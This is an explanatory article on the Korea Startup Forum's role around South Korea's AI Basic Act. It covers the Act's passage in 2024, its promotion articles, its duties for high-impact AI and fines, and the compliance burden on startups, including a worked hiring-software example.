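# The Korea Startup Forum and the passage of South Korea's AI Basic Act in 2024

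## The Korea Startup Forum and how the AI Basic Act was passed

The Korea Startup Forum is a membership association of South Korean startups. Koreans shorten its name to 코스포, which English-language newspapers write as Kospo or Cospo. It lobbies the government and the National Assembly, the country's single-chamber parliament, for looser rules on new industries and more support for young companies. The AI Basic Act, in full the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, is South Korea's general law on AI. The Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, after merging 19 bills into one, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act combines state support for the AI industry with duties on firms that develop or use AI, so it could both help and burden startups. No statement on the bill by the Forum itself has surfaced from 2024, so any account of its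 role has to rely on who led it, how it usually lobbies and what happened to the bill.

### The Forum and its members

Platum, a Korean startup news site, reported at the time that about thirty startups began meeting in May 2016 to prepare the association, which held its launch ceremony on 26 September. By then the group had grown to about fifty. Its first chair was Kim Bong-jin, founder of Woowa Brothers, the company behind the food delivery app Baedal Minjok. Financial News' *"If TADA Had Succeeded"... Korea Startup Forum Looks Back on 10 Years* (2026) traces the launch to the trouble over Callbus, a late-night shared-bus service, after which founders decided that they needed to respond to regulation together. Park Jae-wook, the Forum's third chair, later had similar trouble with Tada, a ride-hailing service that used rental cars. Taxi operators fought it, the Assembly amended the law in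 2020, and Tada suspended its core service.

When the Forum became a corporation in 2018, it had 230 members and began admitting larger companies and support organisations. It passed 1,000 members in 2019 and 2,000 about three years later. According to Choi's *Kospo Surpasses 2,000 Member Companies Six Years After Launch*, 1,947 of those 2,000 members were startups. The other 53 were "special members", including Google, Meta, the Korean internet companies Naver and Kakao, and several banks and venture capital firms.

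The Korea Startup Forum had 2,237 members at the end of 2023, the count closest in date to the Act's passage, according to the Forum's own white paper as summarised in Platum's *Korea Startup Forum*. Two thirds of them were in Seoul. The largest groups worked in content (232 companies), commerce (206), advertising and marketing (198), and telecommunications, security and data (179). AI is not among these categories, but the Act could still apply to many of these firms because its term "AI business operator" covers companies that build other people's AI into their own services as well as those that develop it. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a column for the news site iNews24, gives the example of an online shop that connects an outside language model to its customer-service chatbot.

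Han Sang-woo led the Forum while the Assembly wrote the Act. The board nominated Han on 30 January 2024, and the delegates unanimously confirmed the choice on 27 February for a two-year term. Han had practised law in the United States before founding Wizdom, a shared-bus company, in 2009, and had sat on the Forum's board since 2018. *Hansangwoo, CEO of Wizdom, Confirmed as Candidate for 4th Kospo Chairman* (The Asia Business Daily, 2024) reports that the Forum recommended Han partly for "experience in regulatory response".

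The same general assembly gave the Forum its first vice chairs and six new committees, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Korea Startup Forum Elects Han Sang-woo as New Chairman*. One of the vice chairs, Koo Tae-eon of Tech & Law Ventures, took charge of the policy committee, so Koo is the person most likely to have handled an AI bill that year. None of the six committees was specifically for AI. The Forum introduced specialised AI bodies only after the Act had passed, announcing an AI industry council in February 2025 and launching an "AI Think Tank" of startups that June.

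Several other associations work on the same questions as the Forum. The one most easily confused with it is the Startup Alliance, a support organisation that is a special member of the Forum but acts in its own name. Kim's *Venture and Startup Sector Urges Swift National Assembly Approval* reports that the two signed separately when five bodies jointly urged the Assembly in March 2020 to protect small firms against technology theft. In 2025 the Alliance co-hosted a debate on the AI Basic Act. The criticism its director, Lee Ki-dae, made there, recorded in Venture Square's *Startup Alliance Holds Discussion on 'AI Era'*, should be attributed only to the Alliance.

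The Korea Venture Business Association and the Korea Venture Capital Association are also separate from the Forum, although both joined it in running the 2025 edition of COMEUP, an annual startup festival. The Korea Internet Corporations Association, which represents the larger internet companies, is separate as well. The Korea Artificial Intelligence and Software Industry Association (KOSA) represents software firms, and its council on very large AI models includes about 150 companies. Han met KOSA's chair in September 2025 to discuss a partnership, according to Venture Square's *한국인공지능·소프트웨어산업협회, 코스포와 AI스타트업 지원 협력방안 논의*.

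### How the Forum lobbies

The Forum's business plan for 2024 promised closer cooperation with the National Assembly on regulation. It has three main tools, and the clearest examples of two of them come from the year after the Act passed. It meets lawmakers, as on 25 March 2025, when it held a policy roundtable with members of the Democratic Party in the Assembly's office building. It also writes programmes for incoming governments. In April 2025, ahead of a presidential election, it published *Scale-up Korea*, along with a demand that The Asia Business Daily put in its headline, *100 Regulations Must Be Lifted Within 100 Days*.

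Unicorn Farm, a cross-party group of 18 lawmakers interested in startups, was a natural partner for such work. It relaunched on 25 September 2024, while the AI bills were pending, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Startup Legislative Support, National Assembly Takes Action*. The Forum later met with Unicorn Farm and several AI startups. The lawmakers present included Lee Hae-min, who had sponsored one of the 19 AI bills. Because this meeting took place after the Act passed, it does not show whether the two sides had discussed the bill beforehand.

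The third tool is the public statement, and the best example dates from 2020. On 5 March that year, the Assembly's science and technology committee approved a batch of 18 bills. One would end the privileged status of South Korea's official digital certificates, which people had needed for online transactions since 1999 and widely disliked. Another would rewrite the Framework Act on National Informatization and, among other things, give the government a basis for supporting the AI industry and its workforce. Both bills still had to pass two more stages, and the Assembly's four-year term was about to end. Any bill that the Assembly has not passed by the end of its term lapses.

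A week later the Forum, led by three co-chairs who had taken office two weeks earlier, issued a statement about five of the bills. Buaeri reports in *Kospo Urges Passage of Electronic Signature Act* that the Forum warned that, without prompt discussion, the bills ran a high risk of automatic disposal and startups might miss a "golden time" for growth. It asked both parties to use the rest of the term for "non-contentious science and technology bills".

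The Forum shrewdly asked only for time on the agenda for bills the committee had already approved, and did not reopen their content. According to Lim, in *The 20th National Assembly Passes 133 Bills in Final Plenary Session (Comprehensive)*, the Assembly passed the Electronic Signature Act in its last session, on 20 May, with 171 votes from the 173 members present, while about 15,000 other bills stood to lapse nine days later. It is unclear how much the Forum contributed, because the bill had almost no opponents and mainly needed to be scheduled, and others also wanted the certificates gone. The session did not entirely favor internet businesses, since the Assembly also required online services to remove and block sexual-exploitation material, with prison terms for those that failed to.

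### From the first bill to the merged one

The first bill for a general AI law reached the 21st National Assembly in July 2020. Early drafts followed a principle of "permit first, regulate later", under which firms could release AI products freely and the state would step in afterwards if needed. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer interviewed by Andrews in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, says that worries about generative AI and deepfakes then stopped the bill. The Assembly's term ended in May 2024 without a general AI law, so the bill lapsed and supporters had to start again.

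The 22nd Assembly received 19 AI bills within about six months. In *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), the law firm Shin & Kim attributes five to the ruling People Power Party, twelve to the opposition and two to both sides together. Because both sides had sponsored bills, the parties had little reason to argue over whether to have a law at all. According to Min, most of the debate this time was about which part of government would oversee enforcement and how far regulation should go.

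The science committee merged the 19 texts into a single "alternative" bill, as is usual when several proposals cover the same ground, and approved it on 26 November 2024. Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the vote was unanimous. This kind of merger matters to a lobby because the new text need not match any of the originals and can include provisions that none of them contained. One member soon complained that this bill did include such provisions.

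The first half of the bill promotes the AI industry through state support for research, technical standards, training data, data centres, regional AI clusters and skilled staff, with separate articles on small firms (Article 17) and startups (Article 18). The second half places duties on AI business operators. They must tell users when a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, manage the risks of very large systems, and take further precautions with high-impact AI. High-impact AI means AI in listed areas that may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The Ministry of Science and ICT may investigate suspected breaches, and fines go up to 30 million won. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, the Korean law bans no type of AI outright. The promotion articles are less binding than the duties on companies. They mostly direct the government to adopt policies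 and, as Shin & Kim point out, leave the content of those policies open. The Act also leaves many details of the duties to an enforcement decree, the government regulation that fills in a statute.

### Martial law and the Judiciary Committee

After a bill leaves its own committee, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee checks its wording and its fit with existing law, and then the full Assembly votes on it. The AI bill had reached the same point as the Forum's favoured bills in March 2020. The Assembly's term was not about to end this time, but on 3 December President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Assembly voted the decree down within hours and turned to impeachment, and other business stopped.

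On 11 December the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, told reporters that the bill "needs to be passed quickly for the country" and that the procedures were almost complete. The Asia Business Daily's *Minister of Science and Technology Yusangim* (2024) reported that everyone had expected the law to pass within the year, but that its passage was now uncertain. The Judiciary Committee took up the bill on 17 December, three days after the Assembly impeached Yoon.

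The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that committee members agreed the law should pass soon but disagreed about several of its provisions. The sharpest exchange was about defence. Article 4 exempts AI for defence or national security and lets a presidential decree define what qualifies. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party objected that this amounted to "broadly excluding everything". The meeting took place two weeks after martial law was declared, and Kim said that someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during what Kim called the insurrection. Kim asked whether the exemption would cover AI used that way, and wanted the law to treat defence AI as high-impact instead. Yoo replied that a basic law should stay basic and that separate legislation could deal with defence later, and the exemption stayed in.

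Parts of the government disagreed over copyright. Jeong Hyang-mi, who headed the copyright bureau at the culture ministry, asked the committee to make developers of generative AI disclose a list of their training data. This would have burdened AI startups and perhaps exposed them to legal risk, since rights holders could have searched the list for their own works. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party called the proposal unacceptable and argued that an extra clause was unnecessary because special provisions in other laws already took precedence over the Act. Yoo then told the committee that Han Duck-soo, the prime minister standing in for the impeached president, had settled the matter that morning, and suggested that Jeong had bypassed the proper hierarchy. The clause was not added, but the Act does contain a narrower rule that requires operators of high-impact AI to prepare a plan for explaining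 their system, including an outline of its training data.

The third objection came from Park Jun-tae of the ruling party, who complained that the power to carry out fact-finding investigations had been added only in the merged bill. Park's colleagues kept the provision, and the committee approved the bill the same day.

### The final vote and promulgation

The full Assembly passed the Act on 26 December, with 260 of the 264 lawmakers taking part in favour. The margin was too large for any industry group's support to have decided the floor vote, so if lobbying changed the Act, it did so earlier, while the science committee was merging the bills. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) presented the result as good news for business, quoting Yoo as saying that the law would remove uncertainty for companies and encourage large public and private investments. The ministry also promised to prepare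 the subordinate rules in the first half of 2025.

The Act went to the government on 10 January 2025. Choi Sang-mok, by then acting president, had 15 days to promulgate it or return it to the Assembly. As expected, the government promulgated it, on 21 January, as Act No. 20676. A Korean statute normally takes effect 20 days after promulgation, but this one allowed a year for the ministry to write the decree and companies to prepare. During that year the Assembly passed a first amendment, which among other things renamed the national AI committee. The amendment was promulgated on 20 January 2026, and the AI Basic Act came into force two days later.

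## Why startups wanted a law quickly, and one built around promotion

### What the Forum said in 2024

Neither the Forum nor Han Sang-woo nor Koo Tae-eon is known to have said publicly in 2024 whether the Assembly should pass the AI Basic Act. When Han took over in February 2024, the theme was the falling number of startups, which Han compared to the country's low birth rate, according to The Asia Business Daily. The Forum reviewed the year at its general assembly on 25 February 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Kospo Establishes AI Industry Council* (2025) covers the new committees and a rise of about 20% in regular members, but mentions no campaign on the AI law. Choi Ji-young, who later spoke for the Forum about the Act, became an executive director only around the time of that meeting. The public case for quick passage came from the head of one AI startup, several unnamed industry officials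 and the government.

### The case for speed

Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the AI startup FortyTwoMaru, said it was right to pass the Act quickly to bring AI into a legal system. Kim said detailed discussion of copyright, people's rights over their own image and the right to train AI on data should begin afterwards. To promote the industry, Kim suggested state research projects "designed to tolerate startup failures", or direct subsidies. The remarks appear in The Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*, about the Judiciary Committee's approval of the bill on 17 December 2024.

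Together with what industry officials told newspapers that month, this makes a fairly complete argument for the Assembly to pass the law now. The reasoning is that firms face uncertainty without a law, a basic law gives state support a legal basis, and the details can come later.

For nearly two years, startups could expect an AI law without knowing what it would require. The previous Assembly had combined seven AI bills into one, which passed a subcommittee in February 2023 and then stalled, according to Legal 500, a guide to law firms. In April 2024 the Ministry of Science and ICT was still urging lawmakers to pass it, as The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations* reported. The bill lapsed the next month.

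The Act was supposed to give firms certainty, but it leaves many details of what they must do to the enforcement decree. In January 2026 the only policy employee at one AI startup was working through 420 pages of subordinate rules and guidelines and could do almost nothing else, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*. The same newspaper's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act* reported that only 2% of 101 AI companies surveyed were prepared to comply. It also reported that, a year after the Assembly passed the Act, the Forum's Choi Ji-young was asking for clear standards and lower compliance costs.

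Supporters can reply that a ministry can correct a decree faster than the Assembly can correct a statute. Events in 2026 partly support this. The ministry published a draft revision of the decree on 21 May, as Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains, and the revised decree took effect two months later. But a decree can only fill in what the Act leaves open, and changing the Act itself requires another vote in the Assembly.

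Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. Kim Woo-young's bill would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from the duty to label AI output. Ahn Cheol-soo's would divide the labelling duty between firms that develop AI and firms that build services on it. Before the Act passed, some startups had wanted responsibility clearly divided between AI developers and distributors, according to a survey described in Korea Economic Daily's *'AI Basic Law' Passed by National Assembly*. Kim Woo-young and Ahn Cheol-soo had each sponsored one of the 19 original bills, as Shin & Kim's list shows.

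The government was supporting AI before the Act took effect, which weakens the claim about a legal footing for support. The National AI Committee began work in September 2024, according to Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), and the AI Safety Institute existed by that November, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The Act later gave both bodies a legal basis. On 20 February 2025, eleven months before the Act took effect, the Ministry of SMEs and Startups brought the committee a plan for AI startups, *AI 스타트업 육성을 통한 AI 활용 확산방안* (2025). It set a target of five AI "unicorns", private companies worth at least a billion dollars, by 2027. South Korea had none at the time. The plan also aimed to move the country from 12th to 5th in a global assessment of how small firms use AI.

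A statute makes support harder to withdraw. This mattered in December 2024, when the Assembly had just impeached the president and an early election was possible. A statute can also do things a ministry's spending programme cannot, such as change who is liable for a loss.

Leaving the details for later had mixed results. Training data, one of the topics that Kim Dong-hwan wanted to discuss after enactment, was still unsettled in June 2026. That month Lee Hun-gi, another sponsor of one of the 19 bills, proposed amending the Act to let developers train AI on data that is not personal. Defence AI also remained unsettled. The science minister had told the Judiciary Committee in 2024 that separate legislation could deal with it, but the government's AI strategy committee did not decide to pursue such a law until November 2026, according to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*. At the same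 meeting, the committee resolved to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. That fits the idea of passing a basic law first and expanding it later, although it also means that the first version has a lasting effect on later legislation.

Kim Dong-hwan's list left out the duties on AI business operators, which took up startups' time in January 2026. An unnamed industry official had already told The Asia Business Daily in December 2024 that the bill caused little disagreement because it held "only basic content", but that the industry would react badly if follow-up policies turned into regulation. By supporting a law with few details, firms avoided a fight over them in the Assembly and left more decisions to the ministry.

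Moving quickly also left less time to examine the text. On 31 October 2024, four civil-society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, commented on 11 pending bills in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*. Less than four weeks later, the science committee merged 19 bills. In September, Kang Min-gu, who chaired the National AI Committee's legal committee, had already described the Assembly as "rushing". In The Asia Business Daily's *Attorney Kang Mingu Appointed Chair of Legal and Institutional Committee*, Kang argued that lawmakers should study American practice as well as the EU's and lean towards the American model.

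Waiting was also risky, as the fate of the previous bill had shown, so the case for speed was politically sound. The claim that a quick law would soon let firms know which rules applied to them was much less convincing.

### What "promotion rather than regulation" could mean

The phrase "built around promotion" covers several different demands. Kim Dong-hwan did not ask for a law that fits the phrase literally, with no duties and only support such as research money, data and training. The Act is not such a law either.

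Others accepted the duties but wanted them to start later than the support. On 25 February 2025, Park Seong-ho, chair of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, asked the Assembly's science committee to let the promotion provisions go ahead and to wait two to three years before applying the rest. The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports the request, which came from the association, not the Forum. It would have gone further than the grace period the ministry eventually offered, because it would have delayed the duties themselves, while the grace period only suspends the penalties.

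The previous Assembly's bill contained the principle "permit first, regulate later", under which the state may step in only after a product's release. This timing can matter more to a startup than the size of any fine, since a company with a few months of cash may not survive a long pre-release review. The drawback is that someone may be harmed before the state acts.

Korean AI startups favoured this "permit first" principle in a survey by DPA, a non-profit organisation for Asian digital startups, according to Korea Economic Daily. They also agreed that the country needed an AI law, so they did not see the principle as an argument against legislating. The newspaper does not report how many firms DPA surveyed, and the result cannot be taken as the view of the Forum's members.

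The Act as passed only partly follows the principle. Firms do not need a licence for every AI product, but, as Lee Kwang-wook explains, an operator must check before launch whether its product counts as high-impact AI, and must also give any notice to users in advance. A startup therefore has some work to do before release, even if no official has to approve the result.

Promotion can also mean relief from other laws. At a public hearing on the AI bills in September 2024, Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, asked for special exceptions to speed up innovation, including a personal data "sandbox" that would let firms test products under relaxed rules. Other experts at the hearing stressed the need for regulation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*.

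Former Forum chair Park Jae-wook went further than any of this, calling for "negative regulation" at a September 2026 event with the Forum's past and present chairs, according to Financial News. Under that approach, the law lists what it forbids and allows everything else. Park was speaking nearly two years after the Act passed, so his remark does not show what the Forum wanted from the bill.

When the government calls the Act a promotion law, it means only that support outweighs the duties. This is true on a simple count of articles. In the English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025), Articles 13 to 25 and Article 37 cover developing and funding the industry, while the main requirements for operators fall within Articles 31 to 36. Yang Seung-yeop (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, also finds that the Act combines a European concern for basic rights with an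 American concern for industry, and leans somewhat towards industry.

The Act is less favourable to startups than a count of its articles suggests, because the promotion articles are less binding than the duties. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, praises the combination of strategy, promotion and regulation in one law but warns that the Act's "blunt regulatory mandates" could weaken the rest.

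### What the Act offers a small firm

Articles 17 and 18 are specifically for small firms and startups, but several general articles may matter to them just as much. A young company rarely has its own large datasets or computing centre, so it could gain from the policies on training data in Article 15, the test facilities in Article 24 and the data centres in Article 25. Article 13 supports research and development, and Article 21 deals with finding skilled staff, for whom startups compete with much richer employers. Article 16 supports organisations that adopt AI, which could bring startups customers, and Article 22 covers expansion abroad.

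Article 30, on checking and certifying AI for safety and trustworthiness, appears among the trust provisions but could also help startups. A buyer who has never heard of a company may trust a certificate more than the company's own assurances. A startup official quoted alongside Kim Dong-hwan in December 2024 asked for national standards for verifying reliability and a certification system to go with them.

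Kim Dong-hwan suggested research projects and subsidies, which would fit under the promotion articles, but the government would still have to decide to fund them.

### The Forum's requests and the 2026 amendments

The Forum's own requests first appear in 2025. At its meeting with lawmakers on 25 March, Kang Ki-hyeok of the robotics company Neubility asked for a national AI strategy to match those of the United States and China, support suited to each stage of a company's growth, and easier stock-market listing for technology firms. Jeong Ji-eun, head of the startup Codit, said that public purchasing was important for firms selling technology to government. Venture Square's *Cospo Holds Innovation Forum on 'Again, a Good Country for Startups'* reports both speakers' remarks.

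Jeong then helped to lead the group that wrote *Scale-up Korea*, the Forum's election programme. One of its nine tasks concerned AI technology and global talent, another concerned public data as a source of new AI industries, and a third concerned the use of startups' technology in government. The programme also proposed expanding the regulatory sandbox and giving startups a role in designing the rules that affect them. Venture Square's *Korea Startup Forum Announces 'Scale Up Korea'* summarises the programme without mentioning the AI Basic Act. The Forum was asking for much of what the Act promised, but did not present its requests as changes to the Act.

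Some of these ideas became law in amendments the Assembly passed on 30 December 2025. According to Digital Today, state bodies must now give priority consideration to AI products and services when making purchases. Officials who buy AI no longer have to compensate their institution if the purchase causes a loss, unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This addresses an obstacle for startups, because an official who might have to pay for a failed purchase has good reason to choose a large, familiar supplier.

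The amendments also allow the government to support AI startups through a fund of funds, which invests in venture funds instead of directly in companies. They permit a separate startup fund that members of the public can join. The government's master plan for AI must set standards for releasing public data as training data.

Although the law was supposed to put promotion first, its startup support and purchasing rules took effect on 21 July 2026, six months after the duties on operators, because they needed changes to the decree. The revised decree also created a procedure for confirming which AI products qualify for priority in public purchasing, so a startup may need to have its product confirmed before it benefits.

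On 28 January 2026, six days after the Act took effect, the Forum and two ministries held a briefing in Seoul for more than 200 people from AI startups. The Asia Business Daily's *Promotion Over Regulation* reports that they arranged it because startups had complained that the Act was a burden. Officials and a lawyer explained the rules, and public agencies presented research funding, a scheme that pairs startups with large companies, and a centre offering legal and accounting help. Lee Jin-su of the Ministry of Science and ICT called the Act "a law focused on promoting the industry, not on regulation" and promised a grace period of at least one year. Cho Kyung-won of the Ministry of SMEs and Startups said the Act contained only the minimum of regulation, but conceded that startups it applied to immediately might feel burdened.

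The Forum has since taken a more regular part in this work. On 23 July 2026 it signed an agreement with the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, which runs support programmes for the science ministry. Kim Mi-jeong (2026) reports in *NIPA, AI 스타트업 지원 강화* that the two will cooperate on giving startups access to public facilities, identifying rules that obstruct startups and helping them expand abroad.

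## High-impact AI duties, investigations and fines

### What counts as high-impact AI

Startups can ignore the Act's promotion provisions if they wish, but the duties apply to any firm whose product falls under them. Most of the demanding ones concern high-impact AI. In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), Article 2 lists the areas in which AI can count as high-impact:

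- energy supply
- drinking water production
- health care provision
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- the main operations of transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
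- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

The government can add high-impact areas by decree. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min criticised the ministry for adding none in its September 2025 draft.

Whether AI counts as high-impact depends on how a firm uses it, not on the firm's industry. Lee Keun-woo (2026), in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a lawyer's column for iNews24, gives the example of a car-parts maker that falls into the hiring category because it uses AI to select job applicants. The words "such as" also leave that category open, and Lee thinks it could extend to staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting.

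Under the ministry's guidelines, a system in a listed area is high-impact only if it also poses a serious risk to life, safety or fundamental rights. Seriousness depends on how far the risk reaches, how often harm could occur, what happens if the system fails and how much people intervene in practice. Firms have struggled with this second test. Choi Kyung-jin, the Gachon University law professor who had called for a data sandbox in 2024, said that unclear regulation was worse than strict regulation, citing the definition of high-impact AI as the main example, according to Financial News (2026).

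The government has sometimes been inconsistent about which AI systems count as high-impact. AJP, a Korean news agency, reported that the government considered only self-driving vehicles at Level 4 or above, which need no human driver in set conditions, to meet the threshold at the time. A startup selling hiring software would be unwise to rely on that statement, because the statute includes hiring and the ministry's guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, has a sample compliance document for hiring AI.

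### What operators must do

An operator unsure of the result of its pre-launch check under Article 33 can ask the ministry to confirm whether its product is high-impact AI, but does not have to. The draft decree of November 2025 gave the ministry 30 days to reply, according to The Asia Business Daily. Lee Keun-woo warns that firms should allow for extensions when planning a launch.

Besides the advance notice to users, Article 31 requires operators to label generative AI output. People must be able to clearly recognise the label on output that is hard to tell from reality, such as a deepfake, but a machine-readable watermark can be enough for other output. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) notes that operators are exempt from some or all of these duties if the use of AI is obvious or if they use the AI only for their own internal business.

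Article 34 asks the most of providers of high-impact AI. They must:

- run a risk management plan
- prepare a way to explain, as far as technically possible, the system's results, its main criteria and its training data in outline
- protect users
- have people supervise the system
- keep documents showing that they have done all this

The national AI committee can add measures. Under the decree, operators must publish the main points of their plans and the name and contact details of whoever supervises the system, but may leave out trade secrets. They must keep the records for five years.

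The ministry's guideline makes some allowance for small firms. Existing staff can take on risk management and supervision alongside their other work, and supervision need not be round the clock. A firm can also rely on the developer's risk, explanation and user-protection measures if it buys a finished system and does not significantly change what the system does. However, the allowance is limited because the guideline treats a firm that builds a general-purpose model into its own high-impact product as a developer, and many startups build their products this way.

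Under Article 35, operators need only "endeavour" to assess how high-impact AI affects fundamental rights. They have a commercial incentive to do so, because public bodies must give priority to products that have had an assessment.

Article 32 requires firms with the largest AI models to manage risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry. It affects very few startups because, among other conditions, a model's training must reach a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, one sixteenth of the threshold.

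### Which breaches can lead to a fine

Under Article 40, the ministry can investigate when it finds or suspects certain breaches, or when someone reports one. It can demand documents and send officials to a firm's premises to examine its books and records, as Sun Gyoo Kang (2025) explains in *South Korea's AI Framework Act and Its Obligations for Businesses*. If the officials find a breach, the ministry can order the firm to stop or correct it.

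Article 43 allows fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,400) for only three failures. Failing to give users advance notice can bring a fine directly, as can a large foreign operator's failure to appoint a representative in South Korea. The third is disobeying an order that followed an investigation. The table follows the lists in Shin & Kim's December 2024 guide.

| Article | Duty | What a breach can lead to |
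|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Tell users in advance about high-impact or generative AI | A direct fine |
| 31(2) and (3) | Label generative output and deepfakes | An investigation and order, then a fine if the firm disobeys |
| 32 | Manage the risks of the largest models | An investigation and order, then a fine if the firm disobeys |
| 33 | Check whether a product is high-impact AI | No fine of its own |
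| 34 | Take safety measures for high-impact AI | An investigation and order, then a fine if the firm disobeys |
| 35 | Try to assess the effect on fundamental rights | No fine |
| 36 | Appoint a domestic representative (foreign firms) | A direct fine |

A company that fails to label generative AI can be fined 30 million won only if it also disobeys an order to fix the label. News reports have sometimes blurred this distinction. Firstpost's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, gave the failure to label as an example of a violation that could lead to the fine.

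The heaviest duties therefore do not carry a direct fine. A firm with no risk management plan could avoid a fine by writing one when the ministry orders it to, while a firm that forgets a notice in its terms of service has no statutory right to correct the omission before being fined.

### An example: ten people selling hiring software

Suppose a company with ten employees sells software to employers. The software uses an outside language model to read applications, score the candidates and rank them.

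Hiring is a listed area, so whether the software is high-impact depends on how much it influences the decision. Lee Keun-woo distinguishes AI that corrects typing errors in a CV from AI that ranks applicants, because the ranking in effect decides who is rejected. A recruiter's final choice would matter little if the recruiter simply copied the ranking. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a hiring tool can similarly be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). The company should treat its product as high-impact AI.

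The company must then tell its customers, before they use the product, that the product runs on high-impact and generative AI. A sentence in the contract or on the screen would be enough. If the software writes summaries of candidates, the company must label them as AI output. The Act treats the employers as "users" and the applicants as "affected persons", so the company must give advance notice to the employers. Applicants should still be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a decision.

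Article 34 would take far more work. Because the company built its hiring product on a general-purpose model, it probably counts as a developer and cannot simply adopt the model maker's paperwork. One employee could supervise the system part-time, but the guideline recommends that whoever manages risk be independent of the development team, which is difficult in a company of ten. The company would also need a process for objections, such as having a person review disputed scores. It has no duties under Article 32 unless it trains a very large model. A rights assessment is optional, though it would help if the company wants to sell to public bodies.

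If the company fails to notify its customers, the ministry can fine it directly. If it has notified them but has no risk management plan, a rejected applicant could complain and the ministry could investigate. The ministry would then order the company to produce a plan, and could fine it only if it did not comply. If the company wrongly concluded that its product was not high-impact, it may have neither notified customers nor made a plan. Lee therefore advises firms to record their reasons even when they conclude that the rules do not apply.

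### Whether the fine matters

The maximum fine of 30 million won equals 3% of annual revenue for a startup that earns 1 billion won, and 0.03% for a company that earns 100 billion won. The EU instead links its fines to worldwide turnover, with maximums from 1% for lesser violations to 7% for banned uses of AI.

Most breaches of the EU's high-risk rules carry a maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover or 15 million euros, and Article 99 of the EU's AI Act applies whichever is lower to small firms. The startup with 1 billion won in turnover would therefore face a maximum of 30 million won in both the EU and South Korea. For the larger company, the EU maximum would be at least 3 billion won, a hundred times the Korean one.

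Min calls the Korean maximum fine "a nominal sum", and the Stimson Center argues that it would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies and should rise. Both are right about such companies, but startups have complained mostly about the work that comes before any fine. At a meeting with the ministry in April 2025, one startup representative said that a malicious complaint would force a company to divert staff and time to an investigation, and that this alone could destroy a startup with no legal team (The Asia Business Daily, *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*).

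"Destroy" is probably an exaggeration. Nobody has published figures on what an investigation costs a company, but it can easily be more than the fine. If the ten-person company spends 60 million won a year on an employee, six months of that employee's time costs 30 million won, which equals the maximum fine before any legal fees. An order to stop a breach could be even worse for a company with only one product.

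Companies that obey the law also pay to comply with it, so reducing the fine would do little for an honest startup. Clearer rules and ready-made documents would help more. If the fine depended on revenue, lawmakers could raise the maximum for large companies without hurting startups.

### What the Forum said, and the survey of 101 companies

The Korea Startup Forum's known remarks on compliance from before the Act took effect are similar to this argument about costs. Its executive director, Choi Ji-young, asked for clear standards and lower compliance costs at a meeting at the National Assembly on 6 January 2026. The Asia Business Daily quoted Choi as saying that startups "frequently lack the personnel and resources to respond to regulatory shifts". In the remarks the newspaper quoted, Choi did not mention fines, investigations or the definition of high-impact AI. No version of these remarks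 from 2024 is known.

At the meeting, Choi Seong-jin of the Startup Growth Research Institute said the rules on high-impact AI, labelling and risk management still lacked clear criteria. Jeong Ji-eun, who had helped write the Forum's election programme but spoke as head of Codit, objected to holding AI firms responsible when users remove a watermark.

The Startup Alliance, which hosted the meeting with the lawmaker Hwang Jeong-a, had surveyed 101 AI companies in December 2025. In The Asia Business Daily's English wording, 2% were "establishing and preparing a response plan", 48.5% said they "do not know the details and are unprepared", and another 48.5% said they "are aware of the law but are not adequately responding".

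Those percentages correspond to two, 49 and 49 of the 101 companies, which leaves one unaccounted for. Even if the Alliance had chosen the companies at random, two out of 101 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 7%. The reports do not explain how it chose them, and the Alliance was pressing for changes to the rules. The answers measure how prepared the companies were, but they do not show how many had high-impact products or what compliance would cost them.

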